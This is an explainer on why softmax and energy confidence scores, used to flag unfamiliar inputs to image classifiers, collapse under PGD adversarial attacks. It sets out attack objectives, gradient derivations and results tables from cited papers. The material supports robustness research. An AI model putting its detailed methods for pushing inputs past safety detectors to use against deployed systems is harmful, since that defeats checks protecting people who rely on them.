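# Why softmax and energy confidence scores share the adversarial brittleness of their classifiers

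## What are softmax and energy confidence scores, and what does attacking them mean?

Engineers compute softmax and energy confidence scores from an image classifier's outputs to judge whether an image is of a kind the classifier learned from. The scores take almost no computation, work with any trained classifier, and are the usual baselines in research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They are also easy to manipulate. A change to the image that no person would notice can move either score enough to reverse that judgment, just as such changes can alter the classifier's label.

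### From an image to a score

To a classifier, an image x is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network's layers turn this list, stage by stage, into the features h(x), which are the activations of the layer just before the output. The output layer then computes one weighted sum of the features per class. These sums are the logits. Write zₖ for the logit of class k; it can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

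pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all the classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability and becomes the predicted label.

The softmax probabilities add up to 1 for any image. A classifier of road signs with no output for "none of these" must therefore divide all the probability among the signs, even when the image shows a mailbox. The exponential in softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so one sign can still get most of the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and the top class had an average probability of 91%.

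They worried that such failures are silent, since a medical model may keep producing confident diagnoses for cases that a doctor ought to see. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) give newer examples in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, such as an autonomous car that comes upon an emergency scene, or a food-sorting line where unexpected and possibly allergenic material turns up. A deployed classifier therefore needs to output a second number with the label. If that number indicates that the input is unfamiliar, the system can switch to a cautious default or pass the case to a person, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.

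An input is in-distribution (ID) if it is of the kind the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not. A post-hoc score is a number computed from a trained, unchanged classifier and used to tell the two apart. Post-hoc scores are practical because they require no retraining, preserve the classifier's accuracy, and need no sample of OOD inputs, which are by definition unknown before deployment.

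The oldest of these scores is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

A close relative, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, skips the softmax and takes the maximum logit, maxₖ zₖ. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

energy score(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

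Signs need care here. Liu and colleagues define the energy itself as the negative of this quantity, so that familiar images have low energy, and then flip the sign again when they build a detector. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues write their scores as anomaly scores, where high means unfamiliar. From here on a higher score always means more ID-like, and "energy score" always means the logarithm above, without a minus sign. (Liu and colleagues also allow a temperature that divides the logits, but raising it above 1 made their detector worse, so the plain form is enough.)

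Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 11.11. The MSP is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.665, and the energy score is log 11.11, or about 2.41. Two variations on these logits show where the scores differ.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 2 | 2.41 |
| (5, 4, 3) | 0.665 | 5 | 5.41 |
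| (2, 2, 0) | 0.468 | 2 | 2.76 |

Adding 3 to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged and raises the maximum logit and the energy score by 3. Raising the second logit until it ties with the first lowers the MSP sharply, doesn't change the maximum logit, and raises the energy score a little. The energy score is in effect a softened maximum, because it always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus the logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 1.10 for three classes.

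### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

The detector turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a chosen threshold τ. It accepts the image as ID if the score is at least τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. With τ = 3 on the energy score, the detector would accept the image with logits (5, 4, 3) and flag the one with logits (2, 1, 0). No threshold on the MSP could separate these two images, because their MSPs are equal.

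Engineers usually set τ using only ID images, because those are the ones they have. They often choose the value that accepts 95% of these images. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD images that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better.

The other standard measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as τ varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe it as the chance that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. A perfect score has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing has 50%. Below 50%, OOD images tend to score higher than ID ones, which is rare with ordinary test images but happens with attacked ones.

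AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the MSP can be useful even when the probabilities themselves are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then tested it on photographs of scenes. The average top probability on the scenes was 72%, which is much too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes. Yet the AUROC was 95%, because the top probabilities on real CIFAR-10 images were usually even higher.

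### Why energy looked like an improvement

The MSP can be misleading when a classifier has many similar classes. Given a familiar image of a bird, the classifier may split the probability among several related species. The MSP is then low because the exact species is hard to determine, not because the image is unfamiliar. The last row of the table above shows a small example. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that the maximum logit avoids much of this problem. For a scene classifier with 365 classes, it raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, where the classes hardly overlap, the gain was 0.14 points.

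Liu and colleagues argue from a small identity, which follows directly from the definitions:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest logit minus the energy score. For the logits (2, 1, 0), this is 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, the logarithm of 0.665. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

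With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 33.01% over six sets of OOD images, compared with 51.04% for the MSP. The AUROC improved much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and the MSP had the better AUROC on two of the six sets (textures and house numbers). The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on a single threshold, which the lowest-scoring ID images determine, whereas AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

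Liu and colleagues also claim, as a matter of theory, that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that a higher score means that kind of image is more common in the training data. This is harder to accept, because training on labels does not by itself tie the energy score to a density. If we add the same amount to every logit of an image, and choose that amount freely for each image, the softmax probabilities and the training loss stay the same, but the energy score can take any value. Liu and colleagues reply in effect that training pushes the score up on ID images in practice. Their results suggest it often does, but this is an empirical regularity, with no guarantee for inputs that someone has tampered with.

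Later benchmarks better support the modest claim that energy is often the better score on ordinary images, by a margin that depends on the classifier and the test set. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), with a hundred-class classifier, the energy score reaches 79.05% on one OOD set, compared with 78.47% for the MSP, and 79.18% on another, compared with 76.08%. The maximum logit performs about as well as energy. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc methods on 56 differently trained versions of one network and found that no method was best throughout.

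### What an attacker may change, and how

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. The alteration is usually limited by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) also requires the result to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The budget only roughly approximates what people can see, but it lets everyone attack under the same rule.

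Within the budget, the standard method of attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker first chooses an objective J, some number that the network computes and that the attacker wants to raise. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image x. It then computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that would raise J. Only the sign of the gradient counts: every value moves up or down by the same small step α. Last, the attack clips any value that has gone outside the budget back to the edge, and the round begins again:

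x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(∇J(x′)) )

Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original image, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing up, an attack that starts from 100 reaches 108 after four rounds, and clipping then keeps the value from going higher. If the gradient changes sign along the way because the other pixels have changed too, the value moves back down. PGD can therefore correct its course, unlike its predecessor, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

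PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the network's weights to compute gradients. If it succeeds, an adversarial perturbation exists, but if it fails, one may still exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, they studied the classifier's own loss, so the same may not hold for every detection score.

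### Three situations under one name

The literature is confusing about the choice of J. In a classifier attack, J is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and the attacker wants a wrong label and doesn't care about the score. In a score attack, J is the post-hoc score or its negative. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, complain that "robustness" has been used for both. In practice, papers report on three different situations.

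An attacker may alter an OOD image to raise its score until the detector accepts it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the detector accepts an image of a mailbox, the classifier labels it a stop sign because it has to assign some label, and the car brakes. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, call this attack PGD-max and run it for 40 steps directly on the score.

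An attacker may also take an ID image and lower its score. If the image shows a real stop sign, the detector rejects it as unfamiliar and the car may fail to stop. Stoica and colleagues call this attack PGD-min. It has received less attention, perhaps because people assume a false alarm is safer than a missed one, but the stop sign example shows that this is a poor assumption. Chen and colleagues count both kinds of error together. For softmax scores, they use slightly different objectives, concentrating the probability on one class for an OOD image and spreading it evenly over all classes for an ID image.

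In the remaining situation, the attacker targets only the classifier, not the score. The attack changes the label of an ID image, such as from cat to dog, and researchers then check whether the detector flags the result. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors this way and judged all of them inadequate. The MSP can do far worse than chance against such attacks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that its AUROC for separating clean from attacked images drops to 2.3% at a budget of 8/255, because the attack makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class.

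This last result may not be a failure of OOD detection. Chen and colleagues hold that an image with such a small perturbation should still count as ID, since it still shows a cat. On that view, the detector is right to accept it and the classifier is wrong. Lorenz and colleagues agree that these images are perturbed ID data but want the detector to catch them anyway, since its purpose is to protect the system. Chen and colleagues are right if a flag means "this is an unfamiliar kind of thing". But many users of a confidence score will have taken a flag to mean "do not trust this label", and in that case the detector should have flagged the image.

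The AUROC values aren't interchangeable either. In the two score attacks, AUROC compares ID images with OOD images. In the label-changing test, it compares clean ID images with attacked ID images, and no OOD images are needed. A detector could pass that test and still collapse when PGD attacks its score directly, because the label-changing attack isn't optimized against the detector.

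## How far do the scores fall under attack?

PGD with a budget of 8/255 can almost completely reverse how both scores rank in-distribution and OOD images. Stoica and colleagues took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and raised the scores of OOD images as far as the budget allowed. The MSP's AUROC fell to 3.8%, and the energy score's to 3.2%. They ran these tests as baselines for ROSS, their own defence, but the results are informative by themselves because the attack targets the score directly.

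The classifiers are ResNet-18 networks, a small and very common design. The test images follow the protocol of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors. The CIFAR-10 classifiers are tested on six OOD sets. Two of these, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, look much like the familiar images, and the other four show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 among the OOD sets. Each 40-step attack alters either the familiar images or the OOD images and leaves the others clean. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the OOD sets and three training runs.

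| Trained on | Attack | Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OOD pushed up | MSP | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD pushed up | Energy | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ID pushed down | MSP | 68.4 | 48.7 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ID pushed down | Energy | 72.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | OOD pushed up | MSP | 43.1 | 21.8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | OOD pushed up | Energy | 47.4 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
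| CIFAR-100 | ID pushed down | MSP | 49.7 | 32.4 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID pushed down | Energy | 48.8 | 20.5 | 2.1 |

Stoica and colleagues give no unattacked figures for the two plain scores, so their starting point has to be estimated from similar measurements. On the same CIFAR-10 test, they report 91.15% for a lightly smoothed version of GEN, another score computed from the softmax probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured just over 90% for both scores on a different network, and Chen and colleagues measured 91.61% for the MSP on a third. About 90% is therefore a fair guess for CIFAR-10. The scores have less room to fall on CIFAR-100, where Chen and colleagues measured only 71.89% for the MSP before any attack.

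### What an AUROC of 3% means

At an AUROC of 3.2%, the score still separates ID images from attacked OOD images very well, but in the wrong order. With 100 images of each kind, which make 10,000 pairs, the ID image would have the higher score in only about 320 pairs. If the attack had destroyed the information in the score, the AUROC would be about 50%.

Reversing the rule to accept low scores would work only if someone had attacked every OOD image and none of the ID images. Ordinary OOD images still score low, so the reversed detector would accept them, and an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the scores the other way.

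The detector also stops being useful well before the order reverses. At 2/255, for images attacked to raise their scores, the AUROC is 57.8% for the MSP and 55.2% for energy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The FPR95 is 92.59% for the MSP and 93.80% for energy, so the usual threshold accepts more than nine in ten of these images. At 8/255, the FPR95 is 99.99% for both scores.

Energy's advantage on ordinary images helps little under attack. When PGD raises the confidence of OOD images, the two scores stay within about four points of each other at every budget, and neither is consistently ahead. The differences are larger when PGD lowers the confidence of ID images. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the energy score drops to 2.1% while the MSP drops to 18.5%. I would be wary of calling the MSP more robust on that basis, since a top probability very close to 1 hardly responds to small pixel changes,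 which may simply have made it harder for PGD to get started.

Other post-hoc scores in the same test do little better. When OOD images on CIFAR-10 are perturbed at 8/255 to raise their scores, GEN falls to 3.51%. ODIN, which rescales the softmax and nudges each image towards higher confidence before scoring it, falls to 5.62%. The best of the simple baselines is fDBD, which estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. It falls to 17.86%, so it still usually scores the attacked OOD images above in-distribution ones.

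A poorly designed attack makes a score look more robust than it is, so each figure in the table is an upper limit on the performance the score would keep against the best attack within the same budget. People who propose a defence benefit from weak baselines, but this matters less here because the scores did not survive the attacks.

### The same finding at 1/255

Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 were enough to make detection fail. Earlier studies had mostly altered only OOD images, whereas this one altered both in-distribution and OOD images in the same test. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the MSP fell from 91.61% to 10.34%, and with CIFAR-100 it fell from 71.89% to 2.39%. With both kinds of error weighted equally, the best threshold gave an error rate of 50% in both cases, the same as accepting every image.

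The paper's classifier of German traffic signs holds up much better on AUROC, which falls from 98.45% to 73.27%, but its FPR95 rises from 1.13% to 97.59%. Most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are still ranked correctly, but so many familiar signs now have very low scores that a threshold accepting 95% of them also accepts almost all the unfamiliar inputs.

Attacking both sides effectively doubles the budget, as Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie note in *HALO* (2025). The result at 1/255 is therefore roughly comparable to a one-sided attack at 2/255, where the MSP in the newer test still has an AUROC of 57.8% or 68.4%, far above 10.34%. The two tests use different networks, attack objectives and, in part, OOD sets. The objective that Chen and colleagues use for ID images avoids the flat region near 1. Neither paper tests which difference matters. The AUROC at a given budget clearly depends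 a good deal on the set-up, though the direction of the result does not.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found, in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), that an attack markedly shifted the scores of both ID and OOD images. They argued that a detector has to withstand changes to either kind of image. They trained a separate network to tell the two apart, using features from a classifier that was already resistant to attack, so their method lacks the convenience of a post-hoc score.

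Lyons Keenan and colleagues provide a more recent check at 8/255. One of their baselines uses outlier exposure, which means that the classifier sees a collection of unrelated images during training and learns to give them even probabilities. This works very well on ordinary images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AUROC is 90.63%. It falls to 0.18% when PGD pushes the OOD images up, to 0.37% when it pushes the ID images down, and to 0.01% when it does both. (The score here is GEN.)

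Another test used traffic signs, with the MSP as the score and textures as the OOD images. Outlier exposure scored 98.76% without an attack and 0.41% when both the in-distribution and OOD images were attacked. In the older test, with an attack budget of 1/255, a traffic-sign classifier with outlier exposure still scored 96.09%. The networks and OOD sets aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that the earlier robustness was due more to the small budget than to traffic signs being a safe case.

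All of these networks are small and work on small images. Stoica and colleagues also test on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, but only without attacks. The closest evidence at that scale comes from a different kind of attack.

### When the attacker ignores the score

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors by adding several standard attacks on the classifier's label to the OpenOOD framework. The budget for PGD and the fast gradient sign method was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-1K. They also used DeepFool, which has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that gives the image a new label. The table shows the AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

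| Attack on the label | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, energy | ImageNet-1K, MSP | ImageNet-1K, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 81.1 | 81.0 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| DeepFool | 86.9 | 84.7 | 60.8 | 63.8 |
| PGD | 43.6 | 39.6 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

These CIFAR-10 results look much milder than an AUROC of 3%. DeepFool changed the label of every image, yet the MSP still picked out the altered images fairly well. DeepFool stops as soon as the image crosses into another class, and just past that boundary the two largest logits are nearly equal, so the MSP is low. PGD runs for all its steps, by which time the classifier may be very confident in the wrong label. Neither attack targets the score, so the effect on it depends on where the attack stops.

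Because this test has no OOD images, its AUROC of 43.6% can't be compared directly with the 3.8% from a score attack. Label attacks also aren't always milder than score attacks. On ImageNet-1K, PGD cut the energy score's AUROC to 0.12%, even though it targeted only the label and used half the CIFAR budget. At that AUROC, the detector almost always scored the altered photographs as more in-distribution than the originals.

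Chen and colleagues saw something similar at 1/255, using a threshold that flags 5% of clean images. Among images that PGD had perturbed to change their predicted labels, the MSP flagged 10.75% on CIFAR-10 and only 0.06% on CIFAR-100, far below the rate for clean images. They take the low rates as support for treating such images as ID, but the rates are equally consistent with the attack incidentally fooling the detector.

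Lorenz and colleagues found two detectors partly successful, and both use the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class, adjusting for how those features vary together. The standard version separated PGD images from clean ones with an AUROC of 84.48% on CIFAR-10 and 99.95% on ImageNet-1K. But when Chen and colleagues used PGD to attack a Mahalanobis detector itself on CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 88.53% to 32.54% at a budget of 1/255.

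### The same score on a different classifier

The scores do better under attack when the classifier has been adversarially trained. In this kind of training, PGD alters the training images to raise the classifier's loss, and the network learns to label them correctly anyway. Chen and colleagues trained a DenseNet this way and applied the same two-sided attack at 1/255. The AUROC was 66.73% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.34% for the MSP on the ordinary classifier, and 41.34% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.39%. The detector still isn't usable, because the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 98.44%. The AUROC on unattacked CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 91.61% to 87.23%.

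Lyons Keenan and colleagues train on attacked outliers as well as attacked ID images. On their CIFAR-10 classifier, the MSP has an AUROC of 78.52% and the energy score 79.96% when PGD raises the confidence of OOD images at 8/255. Increasing the attack from 40 to 120 steps lowered their average AUROC by only 0.03 points. The energy figure may overstate robustness, because the attack targets how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread, and its objective does not favor raising all the logits together. The gains also shrink on harder data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, none of the methods they compare reaches an AUROC of 50% on any OOD set when PGD attacks both ID and OOD images.

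The MSP formula is the same for an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one, so it alone can't explain the collapse. These measurements don't identify the cause within the classifier either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adversarial training could have changed the size of the logits, how steeply they respond to the pixels, or which image patterns they depend on, and any of these changes could produce the same AUROC.

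## Why does the gradient that attacks the label also attack the score?

The MSP, the energy score and the loss that a label attack raises are all computed from the same logits. Changing pixels affects each of them only through those logits, so by the chain rule their gradients with respect to the pixels share a factor, the Jacobian of the logits.

### One matrix and four short vectors

The logit Jacobian J holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel value. It has one row per class and one column per pixel value. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so J has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. Each row is the gradient of one logit, the direction in pixel space in which that logit rises fastest. A small perturbation δ changes the logits by approximately Jδ.

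Let S be any number that depends on the image only through the logits. The chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the pixels:

∇ₓS = Jᵀ ∇_z S

The vector ∇_z S has one entry per class, the rate at which S changes with that class's logit. Multiplying it by Jᵀ gives a sum of the rows of J weighted by these entries. Different scores use the same J and differ only in ∇_z S.

The derivative of the energy score with respect to the logit zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax probability pᵢ, so the short vector for energy is p, the list of all the probabilities. In what follows, y is the true label, k is the class with the largest logit, and e_y and eₖ are vectors with a 1 at class y or k and 0 everywhere else. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p_y, which equals the energy score minus z_y. The logarithm of the MSP is easier to use than the MSP, and the two rise and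 fall together.

| Quantity | In terms of logits | Gradient | Short vector at logits (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | energy score − z_y | Jᵀ(p − e_y) | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) if class 1 is correct |
| log MSP | zₖ − energy score | Jᵀ(eₖ − p) | (0.335, −0.245, −0.090) |
| Maximum logit | zₖ | Jᵀeₖ | (1, 0, 0) |
| Energy score | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | Jᵀp | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) |

The second row is the identity that Liu and colleagues used to argue for energy, and it follows directly from taking the logarithm of the softmax fraction for class k. The gradient of log MSP is therefore the maximum-logit gradient minus the energy gradient, so an attacker who can compute any two of these gradients can derive the third.

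All four gradients are weighted sums of the same ten rows of J, so they lie in a subspace of at most ten dimensions within the 3,072-dimensional input space. If the rows are linearly independent, an attacker can produce any small change in the logits with a small perturbation, and so raise or lower any of the scores. The required size of the perturbation depends on the size of J.

PGD, as Croce and Hein formulate it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), accepts any objective, so in practice an attacker can switch from the label to the score by changing one line of code. Chen and colleagues used a single attack algorithm for all the detectors based on softmax confidence and wrote a separate one for the Mahalanobis detector.

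The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits also drives training. Liu and colleagues write out the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows that each update raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. An attacker trying to change the label uses the same proportions with the sign reversed, and changes the pixels instead of the weights.

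### Before and after the label changes

While the classifier still labels an image correctly, y and k are the same class and the first two short vectors in the table are exact opposites, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the MSP. From the same starting point and with the same step size, PGD on the label and PGD on the MSP would take identical steps until the label changed.

After that they separate. The label attack goes on lowering the probability of the true class, which now helps the wrong class that has taken the lead. The dot product of two short vectors shows whether a small step of the logits along one of them raises or lowers the other quantity. For cross-entropy and log MSP, with k now a wrong class, it is

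(p − e_y) · (eₖ − p) = pₖ + p_y − Σⱼ pⱼ²

The sum of squares can't exceed pₖ, because pₖ is the largest probability and the probabilities sum to 1. The result is therefore at least p_y, which is positive, so continuing the label attack raises the MSP. For the energy score, the dot product is Σⱼ pⱼ² − p_y. This is zero or negative as long as the true class has the largest probability, and it becomes positive once p_y falls far enough. A label attack should thus lower both scores at first and raise both later. This is only a tendency, because the attacker changes pixels, and J can distort the angles between these vectors when it maps them to pixel space.

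Measurements in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* fit this explanation. On average over 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, a ten-step label attack reversed the rankings of both the MSP and the energy score.

| AUROC, clean against attacked (%) | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Energy score | 36.6 | 10.6 | 2.2 |

The two scores never differ by more than 0.4 points. At 8/255, the attacked image has both the higher MSP and the higher energy score in at least 95% of pairs. The maximum logit equals log MSP plus the energy score, so it is also higher for the attacked image in those pairs. The attack must therefore have raised the winning logit, not just lowered the others.

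A further run at 4/255, on four of the networks, gives a rough check on the turning point. PGD changed the label of 98% of the images. Among the attacked images, the AUROC of the MSP for telling correct labels from incorrect ones was 10%, so the few images that kept their labels mostly had lower confidence than those whose labels changed. This is consistent with confidence falling until the label changes and then rising, but the evidence is limited because only 2% of the images kept their labels.

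### The same rows, weighted differently

The scores share a Jacobian, but their gradients can still point in different directions. From the logits (2, 1, 0), an attacker could aim for any of the following.

| Change | New logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 2 | 2.41 |
| Add 3 to the first | (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| Add 3 to all | (5, 4, 3) | 0.665 | 5 | 5.41 |
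| Subtract 3 from the last two | (2, −2, −3) | 0.976 | 2 | 2.02 |
| Raise all to 3 | (3, 3, 3) | 0.333 | 3 | 4.10 |
| Swap the first two | (1, 2, 0) | 0.665 | 2 | 2.41 |

Adding 3 to the first logit raises all three scores. The label attack above did roughly the same to the wrong class's logit. Subtracting 3 from the last two logits instead gives the same MSP but lowers the energy score. Raising all three logits to 3 raises the energy score but leaves the classifier undecided among the classes.

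A common shift, the same amount added to every logit, moves the energy score but not the loss or the MSP, because the entries of p − e_y and of eₖ − p add up to 0, whereas those of p add up to 1. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) relies on the same fact when it calls the classifier's decision independent of the energy. The claim is algebraically correct, but in trained networks the two can still move closely together, as they did on the 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers.

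An attack that swaps the largest logit with another changes the label but leaves every score the same, because none of the score formulas depends on which class a logit belongs to. An attack on the classifier therefore need not raise the energy score. An attack on the score can also raise it without changing the label.

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) tests an attack that only raises the "joint energy" of an image and its true label. In Liu and colleagues' notation, this joint energy is −z_y, which is different from the energy score, so the attack lowers the true class's logit without regard to the other logits. This reduced an ordinary WideResNet's accuracy to about 0.1%. Until the predicted label changes, z_y is also the maximum logit, so an attack that lowers a familiar image's maximum-logit score is the same attack and would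 tend to change its predicted label too.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues provide evidence of transfer between scores. Their attack raises or lowers the following quantity, which is smallest when the probabilities are all equal:

energy score − average logit

The attack's gradient is Jᵀ(p − 1/K), where K is the number of classes and 1/K denotes the vector whose entries all equal 1/K. The paper evaluated several scores under this one attack, on its own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255.

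| AUROC (%) | No attack | ID pushed down | OOD pushed up | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.87 | 76.80 | 78.52 | 61.82 |
| ODIN | 90.54 | 77.72 | 79.17 | 62.42 |
| Energy | 91.12 | 78.17 | 79.96 | 62.66 |
| GEN | 91.13 | 78.17 | 79.96 | 62.66 |

Every score loses 11.1 to 11.4 points when the attack raises the confidence assigned to OOD images, and 12.8 to 13.1 points when it lowers the confidence assigned to ID images. An attacker evidently doesn't need to know which of these scores the detector uses.

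The energy gradient Jᵀp is the attack's gradient plus Jᵀ(1/K), the gradient of the average logit, which the attack leaves out. Neither this experiment nor the one on the 14 classifiers measured the angle between the gradients, which would test more directly how far they agree.

### J changes from image to image

These formulas use the Jacobian at the image under attack. A network can have small derivatives near familiar images and large ones near unfamiliar images, so protecting the labels doesn't necessarily protect the detector.

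*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that adversarial training limits how far a perturbation can lower the MSP of ID images. If training keeps the cross-entropy of an ID image below B for every perturbation within the budget, then −log p_y stays below B, so p_y stays above exp(−B). The MSP is at least p_y, so with B = 0.5 it stays above about 0.61. (The paper states its result for the average loss, which also requires Jensen's inequality.) An OOD image has no true label and wasn't used in training, so it has no comparable guarantee. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, a one-step perturbation shifted the MSP of OOD images more than that of ID images.

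A bound on the loss does not limit the energy score, even on familiar images, because it does not stop an attacker from shifting all the logits by the same amount. Such a shift changes the energy score but not the loss.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs with small networks that classify points in a plane. Two squares contain the two familiar classes, two more contain outliers, and the detector accepts any point with an MSP of at least 0.9. All the networks learned to give clean outliers even probabilities. When training also included attacks on the familiar points, the network labelled every permitted perturbation of those points correctly, but an attacker could still perturb outliers so that the detector accepted them. Attacking only the outliers during training protected them but not the familiar points. The squares were far enough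 apart for a perfect solution to exist, but only the network trained on both kinds of attack withstood both.

### Temperature and saturation

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, usually to bring the probabilities closer to the classifier's real accuracy. It replaces p with the rescaled probabilities p_T, and the gradient of log MSP becomes

(1/T) Jᵀ(eₖ − p_T)

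With logits (2, 1, 0) and T = 10, the probabilities are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, so the vector eₖ − p_T is (0.633, −0.332, −0.301). The temperature changes the weights on the rows of J but not J itself. The factor 1/T makes the gradient smaller, but PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so this scaling does not change its step.

Liu and colleagues' energy score with a temperature, T log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), has the gradient Jᵀp_T. A very low temperature gives the maximum-logit gradient, and a very high one gives the unweighted average of J's rows. An attacker who knows T can compute any of these as easily as the original. Temperature made little difference even without an attacker. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* used the MSP to tell correct labels from incorrect ones, and across 16 classifiers the AUROC was 87.6% both with and without temperature scaling.

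Saturation causes attackers more trouble, because as the MSP approaches 1, p approaches eₖ and the vector eₖ − p shrinks towards zero. With logits (20, 1, 0), the MSP falls short of 1 by about 0.000000008, which is too little for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computer stores exactly 1. If an attacker lowers the first logit to 10, its gap to the second shrinks from 19 to 9, more than half of the way to a new label. The MSP drops only to 0.9998, but the energy score falls from 20 to 10.

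In exact arithmetic, tiny gradient entries wouldn't stop PGD, because it uses only their signs. But once the computer rounds some entries to zero, the signs may be wrong, or there may be none left to follow. Label attacks have long had this problem. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) cites Carlini and Wagner's observation that attacks on the cross-entropy failed against networks with large logits. They proposed a loss based on the difference between two logits instead, but Croce and Hein found that even this loss could fail badly when the logits were exceptionally large.

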